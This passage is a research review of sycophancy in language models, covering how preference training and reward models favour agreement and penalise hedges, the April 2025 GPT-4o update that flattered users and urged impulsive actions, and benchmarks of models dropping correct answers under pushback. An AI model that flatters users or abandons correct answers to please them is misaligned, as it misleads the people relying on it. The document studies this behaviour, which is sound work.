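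A mild bias toward agreement among raters is enough for preference training to reward it. If raters prefer agreement in 60% of such pairs, whichever two replies they see, agreeing replies get 0.41 more reward. If a model initially agrees 20% of the time, optimisation at $\beta=1$ raises this to 27%, and at $\beta=5$ to 65%.

However, agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its mean reward is slightly lower.

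The bias is toward whatever the user believes. If raters reward agreement with both supporters and opponents of a policy, the model will learn this bias even from a politically balanced dataset.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might have such a bias because they find agreement more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and reward the reply that matches their own belief. The second reason should matter most when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies. The researchers therefore conjecture that using separate people for the two jobs would make models less sycophantic.

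They didn't test the conjecture. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, had by far the largest gap on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which is consistent with it. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using prompts built from question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters,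 then scored all 128.

The reward models wrongly gave agreeing replies a higher mean score than corrections on about 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions.

The instructions may have changed more than whether the replies agreed with the user. The instruction that produced agreeing replies also told the model to support the user and never admit that the user could be wrong, and a reward model might score the resulting replies higher for their encouraging or confident style. The researchers acknowledge this problem but didn't control for length or sentiment.

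They next tested whether the gap predicts how behaviour changes. They sampled N replies from a Llama 3 model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences, and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). As N grew, the model agreed with users more often on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This matches the theory, but the test is fairly easy to pass because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the replies. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point across the full set of prompts. That comparison is closer to real training, but it covers only one pair of models.

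The same paper derives a penalty on agreement that would stop optimisation from increasing it, but the penalty remains untested there.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more agreeable. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

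The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

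Giving user feedback more weight could make agreement score higher than correction, even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above agreement, and user feedback scores agreement two points above a correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, corrections come out 0.4 points ahead. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, agreement comes out 0.2 points ahead. Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and his co-authors suspect that this arrangement produces the most bias.

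OpenAI's pre-release checks had a similar weakness. The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. User approval thus helped both to train the model and to justify its release. OpenAI later called the release a mistake and said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

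The case is not conclusive, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no measurements of each change's effect, and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Most of the behaviour OpenAI described was flattery and emotional validation, so the case is weaker evidence about models that abandon correct answers.

### Yielding that begins before preference training

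The covariance theorem describes a change from a starting point, and the effect depends on models already agreeing with users some of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models are free of sycophancy before preference training. The evidence on how much sycophancy preference training adds in practice is mixed.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models after each stage of training. They measured factual reversals with SycEval, agreement with users' opinions, and validation in personal advice with ELEPHANT. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The SycEval results, which give the rate (%) at which models abandoned correct answers after rebuttals, are the closest to submissiveness about facts:

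| Model | After initial training on text | After training on example responses | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training lowered the rate in two of the three families, which is evidence against it being the main cause. Human preferences may still contribute, however. In all three families, the replies chosen in the preference data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example responses. Raters' preferences could have reached the small models through those responses.

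Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of yielding have different origins. Every model they tested, including those trained only to continue text, gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt before it answered. The models trained only to continue text already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, these models largely kept the answer, while every model with further training gave it up more often.

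This seems to contradict the first column of the table, but SycEval's rebuttals escalate from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. Their result also doesn't show that preference training in particular is the cause, because models trained only on example responses gave in too.

An average can also hide changes on individual questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of models through 741 stages of training. They inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as the model's own answer, then had the user dispute it. In most lines, models yielded even before they were trained on example responses or preferences, and later training could raise or lower the average. Later training had a much larger effect on which questions a model yielded on. After preference training, the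 pattern was already close to that of the released model, and models with the same initial training but different later training yielded on different questions. The covariance theorem would predict something like this, since the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, and the two effects can cancel in an average.

Wanting approval can't fully explain why models yield to users. In their paper on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues told four recent models, including Claude Opus 5, either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This is evidence against a strategy of pleasing whoever is watching, but weaker evidence against an effect of preference training, which might have instilled a habit of yielding that persists even when the user won't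 see the answer.

### Idealised training and verifiable rewards

The theorem assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the exact solution for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from users who are right can affect how it treats users who are wrong. Real optimisers can also exploit errors in the reward model that are unrelated to agreement. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting which way a given reward will push a model, but unreliable for predicting how far a particular model will move.

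Many developers now also train models heavily on verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking an answer, for instance by running code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. A correct check does not reward agreement with a mistake, and Shapira and colleagues would regard any such reward as a flaw in the check. Even so, this training raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%, a larger increase than preference training caused in any of the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues. In Tülu 3, the same kind of training added only 1.5 points. Checking answers to mathematics problems gives a model no direct guidance on how to treat a user's political opinions, so the effect on them depends on how the training generalises.

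Verifiable rewards don't cover most conversation, and developers who replace human raters with a language model can end up rewarding agreement again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, had a language model turn them into grading criteria, and trained a small Llama model against those criteria. Criteria that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

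## Why training discourages expressed doubt, and whether it confuses the two traits

Preference training also tends to discourage expressed doubt, because reward models usually score a hedged answer below the same answer stated plainly. If raters liked modesty in general, training on their choices would instead make models hedge more as well as yield more to users.

### Early evidence of a penalty on hedges

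Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 questions about capital cities, with 30 common ways of wording a reply. Plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") received a mean reward of 4.03. Replies that stressed certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") averaged 0.82, and hedged replies ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott") averaged −1.86.

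Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 would mean that raters choose the plain reply over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The preference was much weaker in the comparisons used to train this reward model, where hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%), so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking certainty.

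Raters may have had a good reason to prefer answers without hedges. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models to say how certain they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with only 32% of the hedged ones. Raters who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often, and a reward model fitted to their choices could end up penalising the hedge itself.

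*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical replies that differed only in an attached confidence score, 0–3 on one copy and 7–10 on the other. The replies came from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that pairs better replies with worse ones. The reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, whether the reply was the better or the worse one of its original pair. When the better reply carried the low score and the worse reply the high one, the reward models picked the worse reply much more often than they had without scores. Ordinary preference data rarely include such scores, so the reward models probably learned to favour confident wording, or something like it, and generalised that preference to the scores.

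Trained models show the same tendency. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on a set of commonsense questions. Models trained only on example responses used much of the scale, while versions that also had preference training mostly gave scores near the top. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than phrases of certainty before RLHF, and the reverse after it. The evidence on stated numbers is mixed, however. Ulmer and colleagues cite a finding by Tian and colleagues (2023) that stated percentages became better calibrated after RLHF, even though token probabilities became worse calibrated.

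Leaving out a hedge matters because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the opening words of a reply to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that expressed certainty. They relied on hedged replies only about 10% of the time.

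### The penalty in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, one of which led a major leaderboard at the time. They began with the order in which a reward model that knows the answer should rank four replies:

$$r(\text{correct, plain})\ \ge\ r(\text{correct, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

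This ranking scores a hedged correct answer below a plain one, but it still gives a model a reason to hedge when it is unsure. Suppose a plain correct answer earns 3, a hedged correct answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a plain wrong answer 0. A model that is 80% sure earns 2.4 on average by answering plainly and 1.8 by hedging, so it should answer plainly. At 30%, a plain answer earns 0.9 and a hedged one 1.3, so it should hedge. The threshold is 50% with these rewards, and other spacings would move it. If hedges lose reward whether the answer is right or wrong, a model earns the most by never hedging, however unsure it is.

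Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. All five models usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

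The table gives this loss for each reward model before and after a correction described below. The last column comes from a separate test in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model gets right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Loss after correction | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 63% |
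| Skywork-Qwen (0.6 billion parameters) | 30.6 | −1.5 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen (8 billion) | 23.1 | 1.8 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama (8 billion) | 22.6 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama (8 billion) | 27.1 | 0.8 | 31% |

The four newer models all have a larger penalty than the DeBERTa model, which Zhou and colleagues tested. The bias hasn't necessarily grown, because the older model often fails to tell right answers from wrong ones even without hedges, so it has less accuracy to lose. But the bias clearly persists in the newer models. The results may not carry over to the private reward models behind commercial assistants.

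### Why hedging is easier to correct than sycophancy

Fein and colleagues' correction works on a reward model's activations, the list of numbers it computes from a reply just before it produces a score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write each answer twice, once plainly and once with a hedge.
2. Record the activations for every version.
3. Subtract the average for plain answers from the average for hedged ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that roughly represents hedging.
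4. For any new reply with activations $h$, remove the part that lies along $p$ before computing the score:

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The correction reduced the average loss from 22.6 points to about zero, and average accuracy on a general benchmark of reward models stayed at about 70%. It also made the reward models' scores for hedges depend more on whether they knew the answer. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, Skywork-Llama had scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. After the correction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so it usually scored the hedged version higher in the second group.

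The researchers built the direction from the phrase they used in the test, which could have made the correction look more general than it is. So they also examined 257 cases in the general benchmark where the correction changed which reply scored higher. GPT-5.1 rated the newly favoured replies as expressing more uncertainty than the previously favoured ones (3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40).

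Removing the confidence directions completely can do harm. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level that scored highest and whether the answer was correct. Complete removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork-Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama, apparently because the directions in that model carried useful information about correctness.

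The method worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built a direction from replies that agreed or disagreed with an answer the user had suggested, and removed it in the same way. On one set of reasoning tasks, this reduced how often the larger Skywork-Qwen model favored users' wrong answers from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the user was right and the reward model would otherwise have been wrong, the rate at which it favored the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI-Llama did even worse on mathematics, favoring wrong suggestions more often than before (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and helpful ones much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

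A further test by Fein and colleagues suggests why. They trained simple classifiers on the activations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the larger Skywork-Qwen model, a classifier scored 0.93 at telling hedged answers from plain ones, but 0.56 after they removed one direction. Before any removal, classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five reward models at telling agreement with a user who was right from agreement with one who was wrong. The reward models seem to have no single feature for misplaced agreement that a developer could delete.

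This comparison is somewhat unfair because the correction for hedging doesn't depend on whether a hedge is deserved. Hedges can be recognised by their wording, and the correction removes the penalty from all of them. Reducing only misplaced agreement requires a reward model that can detect whether the user is right. Removing only undeserved hedges might be just as hard. The study used only questions with checkable answers, and the researchers didn't train any chat models with the corrected reward models, so the effect on an assistant's behaviour is unknown.

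### Does training reward doubt and yielding together?

Training might confuse humility with submissiveness in two ways. It might reward expressed doubt and yielding to users together, as if both were modesty. Or the two might occur together in a model's replies, so that training on one also changes the other, even if nothing rewards the combination.

The evidence from reward models counts against the idea that training rewards humility and submission together as modesty. All five models in the table penalise hedges, and all five too often favour agreement with a user who is wrong, so their biases discourage expressed doubt while encouraging submission.

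To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose that after users object to a correct answer, a model keeps the answer plainly 40% of the time, keeps it with a hedge 20% of the time, yields plainly 20% of the time, and yields with a hedge 20% of the time. Yielding earns a reward of +1 and hedging a reward of −1, so a reply that does both earns 0. Optimisation has strength $\beta=1$, so each reply is weighted by $e$ raised to its reward.

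| Reply | Share before | Reward | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, plainly | 40% | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Keeps the answer, with a hedge | 20% | −1 | 0.37 | 6% |
| Yields, plainly | 20% | +1 | 2.72 | 45% |
| Yields, with a hedge | 20% | 0 | 1 | 16% |

Yielding rises from 40% to 61%, while hedging falls from 40% to 22%. Replies that admit doubt but keep the answer, such as "I may be mistaken, but I still think it's Canberra", decline the most, and replies such as "You're right, the capital is Sydney" increase the most.

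The example also shows how someone could misread transcripts. Half of the hedged replies yield before training, and 73% do afterwards. Someone who read only these replies might conclude that training had rewarded doubt and yielding together, when it had penalised doubt.

Results from trained models also fit the view that training pushes humility and submission in opposite directions better than the view that it rewards both as modesty. Yao and colleagues used token probabilities to measure the log-odds gap between a model's first and second choices on multiple-choice questions. Post-training multiplied this gap by about 2 to 20. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. So the same training that made models more willing to drop an answer after a bare objection also made them more confident in it. The study used models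 with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured internal probabilities, which don't show whether the wording of replies also changed.

Training could still reward the two traits together. Zhou, Leng and Fein and their colleagues all tested hedges in answers to a question, where a hedge mainly makes the answer less useful. After a user objects, raters might find a softened reply courteous and reward it. Testing this would require scoring all four kinds of reply in the table after an objection, with length and tone held constant.

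### Can training one trait change the other?

If training rewards only hedging, and hedged replies happen to give in to the user more often than unhedged ones, training will also make giving in more common, by the covariance theorem.

In the illustration, half of the hedged replies yield at the start, but only a third of the plain ones. If hedging earns +1 and yielding earns nothing, yielding rises from 40% to 44%, while hedging rises from 40% to 64%. With $w=e^{\beta}$ as the weight on a hedged reply, the new share of yielding is

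$$\frac{0.2+0.2\,w}{0.6+0.4\,w}$$

In this simplified calculation, rewarding hedging can't raise the rate of yielding above 50%, the share of hedged replies that yield, however large the reward. If hedged and plain replies yielded equally often, rewarding hedging wouldn't change the rate of yielding. In a real model, training could also change how often hedged replies yield.

Conversely, if training penalises hedging by 1 and ignores yielding, yielding falls from 40% to 37%. Current reward models do penalise hedging, so a link between the traits can't by itself explain why preference training would make models submissive. The link would be more of a problem for developers who try to reverse the penalty, for example by training models to express calibrated confidence, because a model that becomes readier to admit doubt might also give in more easily.

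Hedging and deference might occur together in models because people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, and models learn from what people write. Ulmer and colleagues gave 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied the relationship that each model had to act out. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers or not at all. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were no harder, so the subordinate role must have caused the extra hedging. This shows that deference can increase hedging, but humility training would backfire only if more hedging also increased deference, which this result doesn't show.

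Yao and colleagues provide evidence that a model's certainty and its tendency to yield can change independently. In both the Tülu 3 family and OLMo 2, preference training made the model surer of its answers, but it made the Tülu 3 model less likely to abandon them after a bare objection and the OLMo 2 model more likely to do so. They name three desirable properties: keeping a firmly held answer after a bare objection, giving more weight to credible sources than to discredited ones, and yielding less when the answer is more certain. None of their models had all three, but each property appeared in at least one model, and the researchers see no evident obstacle to combining them.

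### Spillover from training models to be warm

The best direct evidence that training a model's manner can change its answers comes from an experiment on warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer. They told it to use more empathy and validating language but to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy of the originals. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

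They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London"). About 4 of those 11 points therefore reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user, and the rest reflect a general loss of accuracy.

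The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, even if they stated no belief. It shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Four of the five warm models did about as well as their originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. These results suggest the warm models mostly kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

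Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. Warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate after the researchers adjusted for reply length, so shorter replies don't explain the result either. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

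The control makes it hard to attribute the spillover to the training procedure, although warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the spillover may occur because warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, or because raters rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier training. In either case, the models would already have associated warmth with going along with people, and training on warmth would have strengthened both. If models also associate hedging with deference, training them to hedge could make them more deferential.

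But the experiment trained models to be warm, and a warm reply can sound completely certain ("You're right, the Earth is flat!"). The researchers scored whether answers were right, not how confident the answers sounded. They also trained the models to imitate examples instead of optimising them for a reward, so the result shows that spillover can happen, but not how much of it preference training causes.

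### Spillover from yielding to confidence, and the missing experiment

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training a model to yield also affects its confidence. He used reinforcement learning to reward an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, then measured its calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. This difference could easily be chance ($p=0.38$), so the "collapse" in the title did not occur.

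The experiment couldn't have shown much either way. Besides rewarding agreement, it gave a reward of 0.2 for hedging and up to 0.5 for words that express certainty, so those rewards might have caused any change in confidence. Sahoo measured confidence from token probabilities rather than the wording of replies. He also relied on a rise in training loss to confirm that the model's behaviour had shifted, which is weaker evidence than counting how often the model agreed with wrong answers.

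Whether training a model to express doubt also makes it more likely to yield to users is untested. A direct test would train one copy of a model to hedge where it is likely to be wrong, and another copy on the same answers without the hedges. Neither set of training conversations would include a user who objects. Researchers would then dispute correct answers from both copies and count how often each copy gave them up, comparing only questions on which the two had been equally accurate. If the hedging copy yielded more often, that would be evidence that training a model to express humility can also make it submissive.

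## What happens to answers and confidence after pushback

GPT-5 gave up fewer than 1% of its correct answers under user pressure in one test and 88% in another. The tests differ in what the user writes, how often the user objects, and what counts as giving up an answer, so a reversal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test's protocol. Results on confidence also conflict, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

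### Reversal rates from 2023 to 2025

In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues gave ten models classification tasks and challenged each answer with a message such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The drop in accuracy was much smaller than the share of answers changed, so many of the changes must have corrected a mistake or replaced one mistake with another.

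Newer models vary widely in how often they accept a false claim. In *PARROT* (2025), Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, each in a neutral form and in a form that ended with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct." GPT-4 chose the expert's wrong option on 80% of the questions, and GPT-5 did so on 4%.

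The follow rate overstates yielding, because it includes questions on which the model chose the same wrong option without any pressure. The published counts allow a stricter measure, the share of correct answers that a model gave up for the expert's wrong one:

| Model | Follow rate | Correct answers given up for the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 94.0% | 530 of 573 (92%) |
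| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 698 of 939 (74%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44.0% | 386 of 1,048 (37%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 136 of 1,109 (12%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 73 of 1,156 (6%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 31 of 1,011 (3%) |
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 7 of 1,201 (0.6%) |

GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong option 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had given the same answer to the neutral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 had almost the same follow rate, but Claude abandoned correct answers twice as often.

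PARROT doesn't strictly measure pushback, because the false claim arrives with the question and the model has no earlier answer to withdraw.

### Four objections in a row

GPT-5 did far worse in a medical test with repeated objections. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on diagnosing 897 clinical cases and answering 1,000 biomedical questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Another language model, o4-mini, pushed back on each answer four times, with mild confusion, a restated doubt or misconception, a personal counterexample, and open scepticism. It also judged whether each reply had abandoned the original answer. The table gives the percentage of original answers that the models kept.

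| Model | Diagnoses, after one pushback | Diagnoses, after four | Yes/no/maybe, after one | Yes/no/maybe, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 83.3 | 62.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 38.6 | 44.8 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 53.4 | 15.5 |

Most models held on to diagnoses much better than to one-word answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can qualify and defend an open-ended answer, such as a diagnosis, at length, whereas a one-word answer takes one of very few possible positions, and each objection targets that position.

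The scoring may also contribute. A model that becomes less sure of a diagnosis can keep it and add a caveat, but a model that becomes less sure of "yes" can show this only by switching to "maybe", which the judge counts as a reversal. Kim and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and keep that answer, so some of these reversals may reflect doubt rather than agreement with the user.

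Most of the models also kept wrong answers more often than right ones. On the yes/no/maybe questions, GPT-5 kept 31.6% of its wrong answers through all four pushbacks but only 11.6% of its right ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as badly misplaced confidence. The gap could also come from the "maybe" option. A model that starts at "maybe" has no more cautious answer to switch to, and if the correct answer is usually "yes" or "no", most of those first answers are wrong. The study doesn't test this.

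The low figures for Claude should be treated with some caution. Kim and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended thinking, limited their replies to 300 tokens, and rewrote the instructions for the yes/no/maybe questions after the models refused the original version. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 500 of the cases, it found fewer reversals for every model, but the Gemini models still did best and the Claude models worst.

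### When the evidence is in the prompt

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested whether models resist pushback better when the relevant evidence is in front of them. They used 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments, in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. Koneru and colleagues asked 19 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to choose the rating for each claim. In some prompts, a user argued for a rating far from the experts'.

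One kind of user appealed to authority by writing that several researchers disagreed with the experts' rating. The table shows how often four models still matched the experts' rating as the prompt included more of the assessment.

| Material in the prompt | Mistral (7 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Gemma 3 (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
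| Plus a description of the evidence | 38.1% | 26.6% | 24.0% | 16.6% |
| Plus research gaps | 35.8% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| Plus the experts' reasons for their rating | 58.6% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 47.3% |

When given only the claim, Mistral matched the experts 52.9% of the time and Qwen 50.5%, so the appeal to unnamed researchers reduced their accuracy to almost zero. Both baselines were already below the 53.9% that a model would score by always answering "high". The smallest Gemma scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal, which probably means it barely responded to the prompt.

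The description of the evidence helped Mistral and Qwen but made Llama and Gemma yield more, and the research gaps made those two yield even more. Some of that yielding could be reasonable, because a list of research gaps supports a user who argues that the evidence is thin. The errors in the last row are harder to excuse, because the models missed the answer about half the time even though the prompt more or less contained it. The experts' reasons describe their confidence in the same standard terms as the four ratings.

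However, every pressure prompt ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that gave the user's rating may have been following that instruction without accepting the user's view of the evidence. These results probably overstate how far the same models would move for a user who merely disagreed.

### The UNESCO report of November 2026

UNESCO and University College London presented a more recent report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference. It covers up to 33 models in 13 languages (allAfrica, *AI Gets Climate Science Right*, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026).

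In the pushback experiment, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models in three ways: disagreeing, claiming expertise, and arguing from invented evidence. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that all 15 models gave up a significant share of these answers, most of them at the first objection. *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points after repeated challenges.

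Illingworth points out that the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results for individual models. The overall figures could therefore hide differences between models as large as those in PARROT. He also held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims and the same three kinds of pressure. ChatGPT stopped telling him he was wrong after he claimed to be a scientist, while Claude and Gemini did not give way. Nine conversations per assistant are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that current assistants may still differ.

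PARROT and the clinical study tested models released by the end of 2025, and the UNESCO experiment's results can't be broken down by model, so none of them gives a reliable rate for the newest assistants.

### What counts as giving way

Whether partial concessions count as giving way can change how models rank as well as their rates. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) gave models philosophical arguments against their positions, for example that nobody can be justified in asserting anything. A judge model scored each reply as holding the position, giving way partly, or giving way fully. Ministral 8B gave way at least partly in 86.7% of the 90 cases but fully in only 12.2%. Nemotron 3 Super had the lowest rate when partial concessions counted (23.3%) and the second highest when only full ones did (10.0%).

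Partial concessions are hard to score. On a sample of 30 replies, two human annotators agreed only 70% of the time on whether a model had held its position. The earlier Bayesian calculation showed that a model may be right to make a partial concession, such as keeping its answer but lowering its confidence from 90% to 75% after an objection.

Kim and colleagues count any change of answer as sycophantic, even a change from wrong to right. By that rule, a model that corrects itself scores as more sycophantic than one that ignores the user.

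These choices partly explain the two figures for GPT-5. In PARROT, each question came with a single claim that named a specific wrong option. In the clinical test, GPT-5 faced four messages in a row about its own answer, and changing that answer to "maybe" counted against it. The questions also differed, so it is impossible to tell how much each feature contributed.

### Naming an answer and merely objecting

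Many tests combine an objection with an alternative answer. *Not One Belief* separates them. In its main experiment, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) answered 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right and 81 wrong. The same 200 conversations then continued with different messages from the user:

| The user's next message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
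| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(The right answers "lost" when the user names the right answer are mostly errors in the automatic marking.)

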